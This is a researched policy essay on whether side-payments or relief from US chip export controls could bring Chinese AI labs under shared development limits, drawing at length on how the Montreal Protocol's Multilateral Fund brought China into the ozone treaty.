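# Whether side-payments or access to chips could bring Chinese AI labs under common limits

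## What would be asked of Chinese AI labs, and what could be offered

A side-payment is a benefit that one party to an agreement gives another so that the recipient is better off joining than staying out. Some people propose that the United States offer China money, relief from US controls on AI chips, or something else China wants, in exchange for Chinese AI developers accepting the same limits as American ones. Proponents often cite as a precedent the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries paid developing countries, including China, to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

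For example, DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, would let outside testers examine a new model before release. They would check whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and DeepSeek would withhold it if the results were bad. Alternatively, DeepSeek would keep its next training run below an agreed size. In return, the US Commerce Department would license a chip that it now refuses to let Chinese firms buy. American developers would accept the same test or cap without compensation.

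Such a bargain would have to cover perhaps half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), ByteDance, Zhipu and Tencent. American companies make the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and the best Chinese models are some months behind them.

A lead of months is too short for American developers to slow down alone for long. Suppose the gap is six months, and American developers agree to go at half their old speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. After a year the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, and the gap is gone. A complete stop would use it up in six months. (The sum is too gloomy if Chinese developers lean heavily on what American labs have already worked out, since a slower leader then slows its followers as well.)

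American politics makes the problem worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government with that view will not keep a domestic limit in place for long while Chinese developers catch up. A domestic limit would also leave much of the danger in place. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) note that if even one major American developer stays outside an agreement, almost as much risk remains. The same reasoning applies to a major developer in Hangzhou or Beijing.

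### What "common limits" could mean

Common limits are rules on developing or deploying the most capable AI that bind both American and Chinese developers. They range from a duty to respond when contacted to a cap on how capable a model may become.

Incident notification is the least demanding request, because developers give up little besides some secrecy. Each side tells the other when an AI system has escaped its operators' control or been used in a serious attack.

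With shared tests, American and Chinese developers would run the same evaluations before release and report the results. How much this would limit them depends on the consequences of a bad result, and without any, the tests would only produce information. If developers had to withhold a model that failed, they could lose the income from a product that took months to build.

Limits on deployment restrict how a finished model is used or released. They might require a developer to keep the model out of weapons systems, or not to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model. A rule against publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese companies, because they make the best models with downloadable weights.

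A cap on training compute acts earlier, before the model exists. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a cap of 10²⁵ would rule it out.

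A cap on single training runs would miss the compute that developers use for experiments and for further training of existing models, though. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore propose to cap all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, and try to define what counts. Their definition has to meet three conditions: cutting the counted compute must really slow progress, companies must not be able to escape the cap by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything a company does would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety work and for serving their models to outsiders. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

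The strongest limit is pacing, which means deliberately holding the growth of AI capability to an agreed speed or level, by whatever method the developer chooses.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development. Leicht and Singer attribute the call to worries that AI models increasingly help their makers build better models and that safety measures keep failing inside the companies. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace the automation of AI development. According to Leicht, the industry would next have to agree on what a "paced" developer may do, someone would have to check compliance, and the US government would have to back the arrangement, write it into rules and eventually take it abroad. President Trump has indicated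 that he is not interested, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering".

Amodei's preferred check is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives three kinds of figure that such evaluators could follow: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee what AI agents do on its systems, and how it divides its compute.

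In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss L is the average of −ln p over a long text, and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as a person guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die. More capable models have lower loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt a series of thresholds on this scale, together with other measurements, and a lab would cross each threshold only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pachocki also calls these thresholds "common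 limits", but they are voluntary commitments by individual labs, and a treaty with China would need firmer commitments.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

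Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Labs could easily game the limit, and it would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

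Including a Chinese developer would add a fourth difficulty, because a model trained mostly on Chinese will have a different loss on an English text. Loss also depends on how the model splits the text into tokens, so two labs can compare figures only if they first agree on the text and the way to split it.

Altman and Brockman consider AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the national perspective, they see countries with a growing stake in building the most capable systems, which is a fair description of the obstacle to common limits. Under Pachocki's scheme, which Kaplan takes up, each company could commit itself without waiting for a treaty. Nothing in the method would stop Moonshot or Alibaba from doing so, but it offers them no particular reason to.

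In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. So Anthropic, the company that has pressed hardest for pacing, also opposes selling China the chips that a bargain might offer.

The form of the limit also determines how much China would give up, and so how large a payment Beijing could ask for. A ceiling set at the same level for everyone binds the leader first. If it is set at today's American frontier, Chinese developers can keep advancing for months before they reach it, and they might accept it for very little because they would be catching up in the meantime. If the limit instead restricts how much both sides may advance each year, the gap stays where it is and China gives up its chance to close it.

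### Why chips matter, and what US rules allow

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months, and they need more chips to serve the finished model to customers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and attributes democracies' lead in it to American chips. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) described access to advanced chips and the tools to make them as the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in export controls, but the US government reasons in much the same way.

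Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has built up export controls, which require a licence to sell certain chips, equipment or computing services to listed countries or firms. As of early December 2026, the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip China could legally buy before, and has advantages in software and large-scale networking over the Ascend chips made by the Chinese firm Huawei.

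The H200 became available through a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge license applications case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the H200's is about 15,800. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse applications for chips above either ceiling.

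Even below them the seller has to meet a list of conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

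This is already conditional access, in that supply depends on the recipient's conduct. But the conditions protect American supply and security, and none requires a Chinese developer to test a model or cap a training run.

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to firms outside China that have a Chinese parent. The Bureau restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. For sales outside China, the presumption of refusal applies even to the H200. An exporter might therefore get a licence to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai, but probably not to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

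Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could avoid these restrictions through remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without owning or importing the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It changed its position in mid-November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The text of the rule, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions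 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), gives the narrower aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

The rule, described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), took effect on 19 November. The licence requirement applies to the chips, and the rental contract matters as evidence of their use. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold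 by splitting the work across sites. The control also covers chips that are switched to this use after the original sale.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

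The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the US remote-access rule. The figure comes from a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026), and gives little indication of how much of that business will return once licences arrive. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China despite the controls.

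Because the November rule made renting chips illegal, Washington can now offer to allow it as a concession in a bargain, though the rule's drafters may not have intended this.

Congress may limit what a president can offer. The House has passed a bill to write controls on remote access into law, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to export advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

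### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced trade and investment mechanisms, a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

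In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Fortune reported in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither agreement covers how Chinese or American companies train or release their models.

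The announced results of the three meetings include no concession on chips. The tariff cuts cover non-strategic goods, mostly farm products and consumer goods. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule the day Trump left for Asia. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese firms had ordered few.

Chips may still have played a part behind the scenes. Treasury had accused Commerce of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reported. If that guess is right, an American official was already relaxing chip enforcement to preserve good relations, and got no promise about AI in return.

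Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business for that meeting is the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

### The possible payments

Apart from money, most of what the United States could offer is relief from a restriction that it now imposes:

- **Money.** Grants that cover what compliance costs Chinese developers, as the Multilateral Fund did for makers of ozone-depleting chemicals.
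- **Chips.** Licences for more H200s, or for the Blackwell chips that the Bureau now refuses.
- **Rented compute.** Licences for data centres outside China to serve Chinese developers above the 12 million TPP line.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** Permission to buy the machines with which Chinese factories could make better chips of their own. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of these, so their governments would have to agree.
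- **Tariffs and market access.** Lower duties on Chinese goods, or an opening for Chinese firms in the American market.
- **Safety technology.** Methods and software for testing models, monitoring AI agents and protecting weights from theft.

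## How the Multilateral Fund brought China into the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty in which countries agreed to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and halons, used to put out fires. These chemicals do the same damage wherever they come from, so every country gains when another gives them up, and each has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

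### Why China and India stayed out

The 1987 treaty let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. With about 1.1 billion people, China could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified. But the treaty contained no specific promise of money, and neither China nor India would sign.

In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano reconstructed the argument inside Beijing over whether to join the Montreal Protocol, partly from interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that foreign suppliers of CFC substitutes would take over the market and that Chinese plants, most of them newly built, would have to close. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch and that the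 treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join because otherwise the makers could not sell refrigerators made with CFCs to countries inside the treaty.

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environment agency to coordinate an assessment of the costs and benefits. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries.

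India took a similar position. Both governments argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of repairing it, while poor countries had poverty and disease to deal with. Early estimates of the aid they would need were $1.4 billion for China and $1.964 billion for India (Tieszen, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, 2010).

They could hold out for this because the treaty was likely to fail without them. China made and used more of these chemicals than any other developing country, and China and India could both have expanded production quickly. Household refrigerator manufacturing was one of China's fastest-growing industries in the early 1990s. By 1997, after the rich countries had closed most of their own plants, China accounted for 34% of remaining world production.

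### What the London meeting gave them

At the first meeting of the treaty's members, in Helsinki in 1989, Chinese delegates proposed an international fund. A year later in London, the members agreed to create one. It started work in 1991 on an interim basis and became permanent the following year.

The Multilateral Fund lists its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, as $160 million. The *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's expert advisers on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, puts it at $240 million. According to Tieszen, China and India made their ratification conditional on a commitment to raise the interim fund from $160 million to $240 million, so the lower figure is the budget without them.

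The extra $80 million was less than 3% of what China and India were expected to need. They mainly obtained a promise that the rich countries would keep refilling the Fund, which those countries have done every three years since. China ratified the London amendments in June 1991, with the approval of the National People's Congress, and India joined the following year.

### How the payments worked

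First of all, the Montreal Protocol gave China more time to phase out CFCs. Industrial countries had stopped making them by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The first binding limit on Chinese CFCs, a freeze on production and consumption, came only in 1999. Until then Chinese output grew, and the country went from importing CFCs to exporting them, mainly to South-East Asia.

To receive money, a government had to draw up a country programme setting out which agencies would manage the phase-out, which policies they would use and how they would track progress. China's environment agency began drafting one in 1991, under pressure from ministries and companies that wanted the money. The Fund's executive committee approved it in March 1993. China also had to report its production and consumption every year.

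The Fund then paid the agreed incremental cost of compliance, which is the extra cost of following the rule rather than carrying on as before. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to work without CFCs, and will spend $200,000 more on the substitute chemical while it adjusts. If it would have had to replace $500,000 worth of old machines anyway, the incremental cost is $1.7 million. The cost has to be agreed, so the factory does not set the figure itself. The Fund also does not pay for the foreign-owned part of a company, and the expert panel takes 15% off its estimates for manufacturing to allow for this.

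An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides on the Fund's spending, so donors alone cannot outvote recipients. DeSombre (2000) recounts in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that, at its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the UN bodies and the World Bank, which run the projects, because it found the programmes confusing and overlapping. Over time the committee left more of the checking to the Fund's secretariat, which sends weak proposals back before the committee sees them.

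For the first few years the Fund paid project by project, and this worked badly in China. The Fund could pay one factory to convert while a competitor expanded, and China missed the voluntary targets it had set for 1996. Donors also failed to pay on time, which left the Fund nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed in December 1994. Zhao and Ortolano cite some specialists who believe that rich countries slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified the Protocol and the main aim was achieved.

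China declared in 1996 that it would meet the treaty's requirements provided "sufficient funds are made available" and it received the technology. It also pressed to phase out the chemicals well ahead of the deadlines, partly because it feared that donors would lose interest. Doubts about the donors thus led China to make its cuts early, while someone would still pay for them, rather than withhold them.

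From 1995 the Fund offered a different arrangement, the sector plan. The government and the committee agree on a schedule for a whole industry, such as halon production, and on a total sum. The Fund pays in yearly instalments, each on condition that the country has met that year's target, and the government divides the money among companies. China first used a sector plan for halons in 1998, then extended the approach to CFC production, car air conditioning, solvents and other sectors. By 1999 it had met the freeze on CFCs and also the freeze on halons, which was not due until 2002.

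### A worked case: the 2013 agreement on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many products. They also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, and developing countries have to phase them out by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. China is the largest producer of HCFCs.

In 2013 the committee agreed to give China up to $385 million to end HCFC production, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. The first stage was worth $95 million over four years. In return, China had to freeze production by 2013 and cut it by 10% by 2015 (UNEP, 2013). The World Bank's *China Phase-Out of Ozone Damaging Chemicals Brings Climate Benefits* puts the cut at 47,000 tonnes from 2010 levels, so the Fund paid about $2,000 for each tonne of annual production cut in this stage.

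China received the money in exchange for yearly reductions that inspectors had verified, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant* (2013). If the reductions did not happen, China would not receive the next award. Any interest it earned on earlier payments would be deducted from later ones.

Other terms were meant to stop producers from taking the money and continuing to make HCFCs. China had to dismantle the production lines that made only HCFCs for controlled uses. It also had to retire idle capacity, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations. Plants that took the money could not keep making HCFCs to sell as feedstock for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit.

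The Chinese government estimates that the whole phase-out will prevent the emission of 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs, with a warming effect equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $385 million, that is about five cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. The government has a reason to estimate high, but even if its figure is ten times too high, the price is only about 50 cents per tonne.

China has kept to the schedule so far. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that the country had halved its HCFCs by 2023. The expert panel reports that production across developing countries is well below the baseline. China's is the only production plan that still needs money in 2027 to 2029, about $23.5 million for its third stage.

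The feedstock clause turned out to address a real problem. Worldwide, reported production of ozone-depleting chemicals for use as feedstock rose from 744,000 tonnes in 2000 to almost 2 million in 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026). The campaign group adds that total production of ozone-depleting chemicals, by mass, was higher in 2024 than 30 years earlier. Most feedstock is converted into other substances, but about 88,000 tonnes escaped into the air in 2024. The treaty's negotiators had exempted feedstock because they assumed such leaks would be insignificant. Westover and Sheffield have a similar worry about AI, that companies would relabel their work to escape a cap on compute.

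### The trade ban, and what it added to the money

Article 4 of the treaty forbids members to trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals, products that contain them, or products made with them. Its drafters wanted to stop countries from staying outside the treaty and selling to everyone else.

The ban threatened China's exports, which is why the refrigerator ministry wanted to join, but it also threatened China's supplies. In 1991 imports made up 40% of China's CFC consumption and 10% of its halon consumption. If China had stayed out of the Protocol while all its suppliers were members, its factories would have run short of CFCs and halons. This pressure would have weakened by 1997, when Chinese plants met nearly all of the country's demand and imports were down to 5% of CFC consumption.

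The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), analysed how the ban and the payments worked together. The reasoning fits into one line. A country joins if

p + t > c − g

where c is its cost of giving up the chemicals, g is what it gains from its own cuts to them, p is the payment and t is the trade it would lose by staying out. Take a country with a cost of 100 and a gain of 10. With neither payment nor ban it stays out, because joining would leave it 90 worse off. If only a payment is on offer, it has to be more than 90. If staying out would cost the country 60 in lost trade, any payment above 30 will do.

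The value of t also depends on who else has joined, because a country loses much more when it is shut out of trade with most of its customers than with five small countries. Each new member therefore increases what the others lose by staying out, and beyond a certain point the remaining countries have good reason to join even if nobody pays them. Barrett emphasizes this tipping point and also that the threat to cut off trade was believable. Members would have wanted to carry it out anyway, because otherwise CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undercut their own companies.

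A strong enough trade ban could in principle have forced every country to join without payments. But poor countries would then have been worse off than if the treaty had never existed, to solve a problem that others had made. In Barrett's account, the payments dealt with this and so made the threat of a ban easier to defend. China and India were also large enough to trade with each other, so a ban that pushed them into a rival bloc would have lost much of its force.

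The timing suggests that the Fund did more than the trade ban to bring China into the treaty. The treaty included the ban from 1987, but China stayed out for almost four years despite it. China ratified within about a year of the decision to create the Fund, and its ministries had said beforehand that they were waiting for that decision. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive" for compliance and a driving force behind ratification.

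The payments may not fully explain why China joined. Several of the officials whom the two researchers cite came from the environment agency, which ran the Fund's projects in China and gained staff and authority from them, so they may have remembered the Fund as more decisive than it was. The ban was also becoming more costly to China as more countries joined between 1987 and 1991. And the Fund's first budget, $240 million, was tiny compared with the costs that China and India expected. Neither would probably have settled for a share of it and a promise of more if staying out had cost nothing. Most likely, the payments determined whether China joined when it did, and the ban reduced the amount it had to be paid.

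Zhao and Ortolano also mention motives outside these two categories. Chinese scientists had persuaded a member of the Politburo that ozone depletion was a real problem, and officials wanted China to look cooperative and to keep a leading voice among developing countries. These motives probably helped, but they had not been enough to bring China into the protocol before 1990.

### What it has cost

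By June 2026 the Fund had approved $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund had paid out $3.9 billion of this by 2025. The approvals average about $130 million a year over 35 years.

China is the Fund's largest recipient. Tieszen reports that it had received $851 million by July 2009, a third of all the money. Two agreements then added up to $650 million: the $385 million for HCFC production, and $265 million that the committee granted in 2011 to reduce HCFCs by 2015 (IISD 2011). The total is about $1.5 billion, still a third of the Fund's money, not counting anything the committee has approved for China since.

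China received about a third of the Fund's money, but in Tieszen's figures it accounts for 59% of the tonnes that the Fund had approved for phase-out. It received about $3,300 per tonne, while the average for other countries works out at nearly $10,000. Some of the difference comes from small countries, where a programme needs an office and trained staff however little it phases out. Large plants are also cheap to close per tonne, and China had many of them. China says it has phased out about 720,000 tonnes since 1991, more than half of the total for all developing countries (Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026)).

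The payments are cheap but still unpopular in Washington. China still counts as a developing country under the treaty, 35 years after it joined. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, which opposes the arrangement, says that China strongly objected to even discussing a change. It also says the United States is expected to contribute about a fifth of the Fund's $965 million budget for 2024–2026. *H.R. 2115* (2025), a House bill, would bar American funding for the treaty until China loses its developing-country status. E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block* reports that the House also passed a package to claw back money already set aside, including a large part of the American contribution to the Fund.

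Donors have become less generous. The expert panel's latest estimate is that developing countries need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, and only $360 million of that is new money, the Ozone Secretariat announced. The rest is left over from earlier years.

### The CFC-11 emissions

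China declared that it had phased out CFCs by 2010. In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities published measurements showing that somebody was making one of them, CFC-11, again. Its concentration in the atmosphere was still falling, but only about half as fast since 2013 as before. The scientists estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

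According to Yang, the Environmental Investigation Agency then bought chemical samples undercover from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make rigid insulating foam. It estimated Chinese emissions at between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. China had tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out the HCFC that foam makers had been using. These changes made the legal chemical expensive, so some companies went back to CFC-11, which was illegal but cheaper.

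Air measurements then located the source more closely. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, a little over half of the worldwide increase. The rise was mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The Chinese delegation at first condemned the campaigners' report as "baseless accusations", though it treated the scientific paper with respect. The government was already investigating. Between August and October 2018 inspectors visited 1,172 companies, found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and identified two production sites with 29.9 tonnes. That autumn China told the other members that its monitoring system was extremely weak. Inspectors with portable detectors carried out a second national campaign in the summer of 2019. Emissions then dropped sharply, soon enough to avoid any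 substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

This was a serious breach, but it ended within about two years of discovery, which counts in the treaty's favour. Measurements from outside the country worked, and the people taking them did not need China's permission. The inspectors' 29.9 tonnes was about 0.3% of one year's emissions on the campaigners' estimate, so if the treaty had depended on Chinese inspections alone, the other members might have believed there was almost nothing to find. An AI training run leaves no chemical trace in the air, so checking limits on AI would need other methods.

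The Fund's own checks did not detect the problem either. They cover the plants and sectors that a government reports, and the violators were mostly small foam makers and their unregistered suppliers. Japan warned at a 2018 meeting that it might find it difficult to keep supporting the Fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11.

### Paying too much for HFC-23

A second failure happened outside the Fund, in a scheme that paid some of the same kinds of factory on a different principle. Plants that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which is cheap to destroy. HFC-23 does little harm to the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate as much as roughly 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

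Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in rich countries could meet part of their climate obligations by buying credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. A plant that burned its HFC-23 earned credits based on how much warming this prevented, regardless of what the burning cost. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits for HFC-23 would be worth about €4.7 billion, while burning the gas would cost less than €100 million.

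At these prices the waste gas could be worth more than the refrigerant. An owner could earn more by making extra HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, or by running the plant to produce more HFC-23 per tonne of product. The Environmental Investigation Agency blames this incentive for the eventual withdrawal of HFC-23 credits and much of the later distrust of carbon offsets.

The Multilateral Fund now pays for HFC-23 reduction too, but it covers only the cost of the work, as it does elsewhere, so a plant has little to gain from creating more waste. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members were still discussing why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can account for. Yang notes that rising levels of HFC-23 and of the pesticide methyl bromide in 2023 and 2024 have again drawn suspicion to China.

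### What the success depended on

DeSombre admires the treaty but warns that the ozone problem was easier to solve than most. Several features of the problem mattered to the bargain with China.

Companies could replace CFCs, and some of the main producers developed the substitutes. The American manufacturer DuPont came to support international rules, which would create demand for its new products and bind its foreign competitors. A Chinese refrigerator factory that gave up CFCs kept making refrigerators. The payments achieved much less where there was no good substitute. Chinese farmers and tobacco growers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide, and the alternatives had not been tested in Chinese conditions. By 2003 China had still not ratified the treaty's later amendments, which restrict methyl bromide, even though it lost further aid as a result. An AI developer that agrees not to train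 a larger model has no comparable substitute to sell.

The costs were modest, and accountants could calculate them, whether for a new foam production line or the closure of a chemical plant. All the funding the Fund has approved since 1991 comes to little more than a third of the $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis counts as delayed or cancelled since the November rule on remote access. But nobody can look up the incremental cost of not building a more capable AI model, because it depends on what the model would have earned and what rivals do in the meantime.

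The chemicals came from a limited number of identifiable plants and had fairly well-defined uses. The CFC-11 episode happened where this was least true, among small companies that nobody had been watching closely. AI may be easier in this respect for now, because common limits would have to cover only about half a dozen Chinese companies.

Finally, CFCs had little military value, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to fear that the other would become stronger by cheating. Halons protect aircraft from fire, but the treaty allows exemptions for essential uses. Money and equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators did not help China make more CFCs, whereas AI chips would add to the activity that an agreement is meant to limit.

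## The case for offering chips or other benefits in return for limits

China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries promised to pay, and supporters of an AI bargain expect China to need a similar reason to join. A limit on how fast both sides may advance would keep American developers ahead for as long as it lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, prefers threats to payments but also starts from the premise that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

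### Why paying might work

Barrett's condition for joining the ozone treaty needs a new term for AI. Rich countries were cutting their CFCs whether or not China joined, so China could benefit from those cuts while staying outside. American AI developers would probably accept limits only if Chinese developers did too. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said in September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). American limits are therefore something that China could get by joining. If they are worth a to Beijing, it joins when

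p + a > c − g

where, as before, p is the payment, c the cost to China of its own restraint and g what it gains from that restraint. (The lost-trade term drops out, because the idea is to pay China and not to punish it.) With a cost of 100 and a gain of 10, as in the earlier example, China would accept any payment above 40 if it valued the American limits at 50.

There is some reason to think that a is large. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, suspects that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about its own labs, which it believes it controls, than about an American lab rushing to release a model that nobody can control. Around the start of September, Chinese state television posted two conditions for talks on AI. Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies equally, and the two sides must separate real security threats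 from technological competition. Neither condition mentions chips, though the second could easily become a complaint about export controls.

Relief from those controls is a convenient incentive because Washington already has the power to grant it. A chip licence needs no appropriation, unlike a contribution to the Multilateral Fund, and the Chinese buyer pays Nvidia for the chips.

Washington also grants some of this relief without asking for anything on AI safety in return, by licensing H200 sales to China. It could add a safety condition without selling any more chips. If Chinese firms then refused the H200s, Nvidia would lose some sales and Washington would learn how much the firms valued the chips. Chinese firms have ordered few H200s so far, so the United States might have to offer something better.

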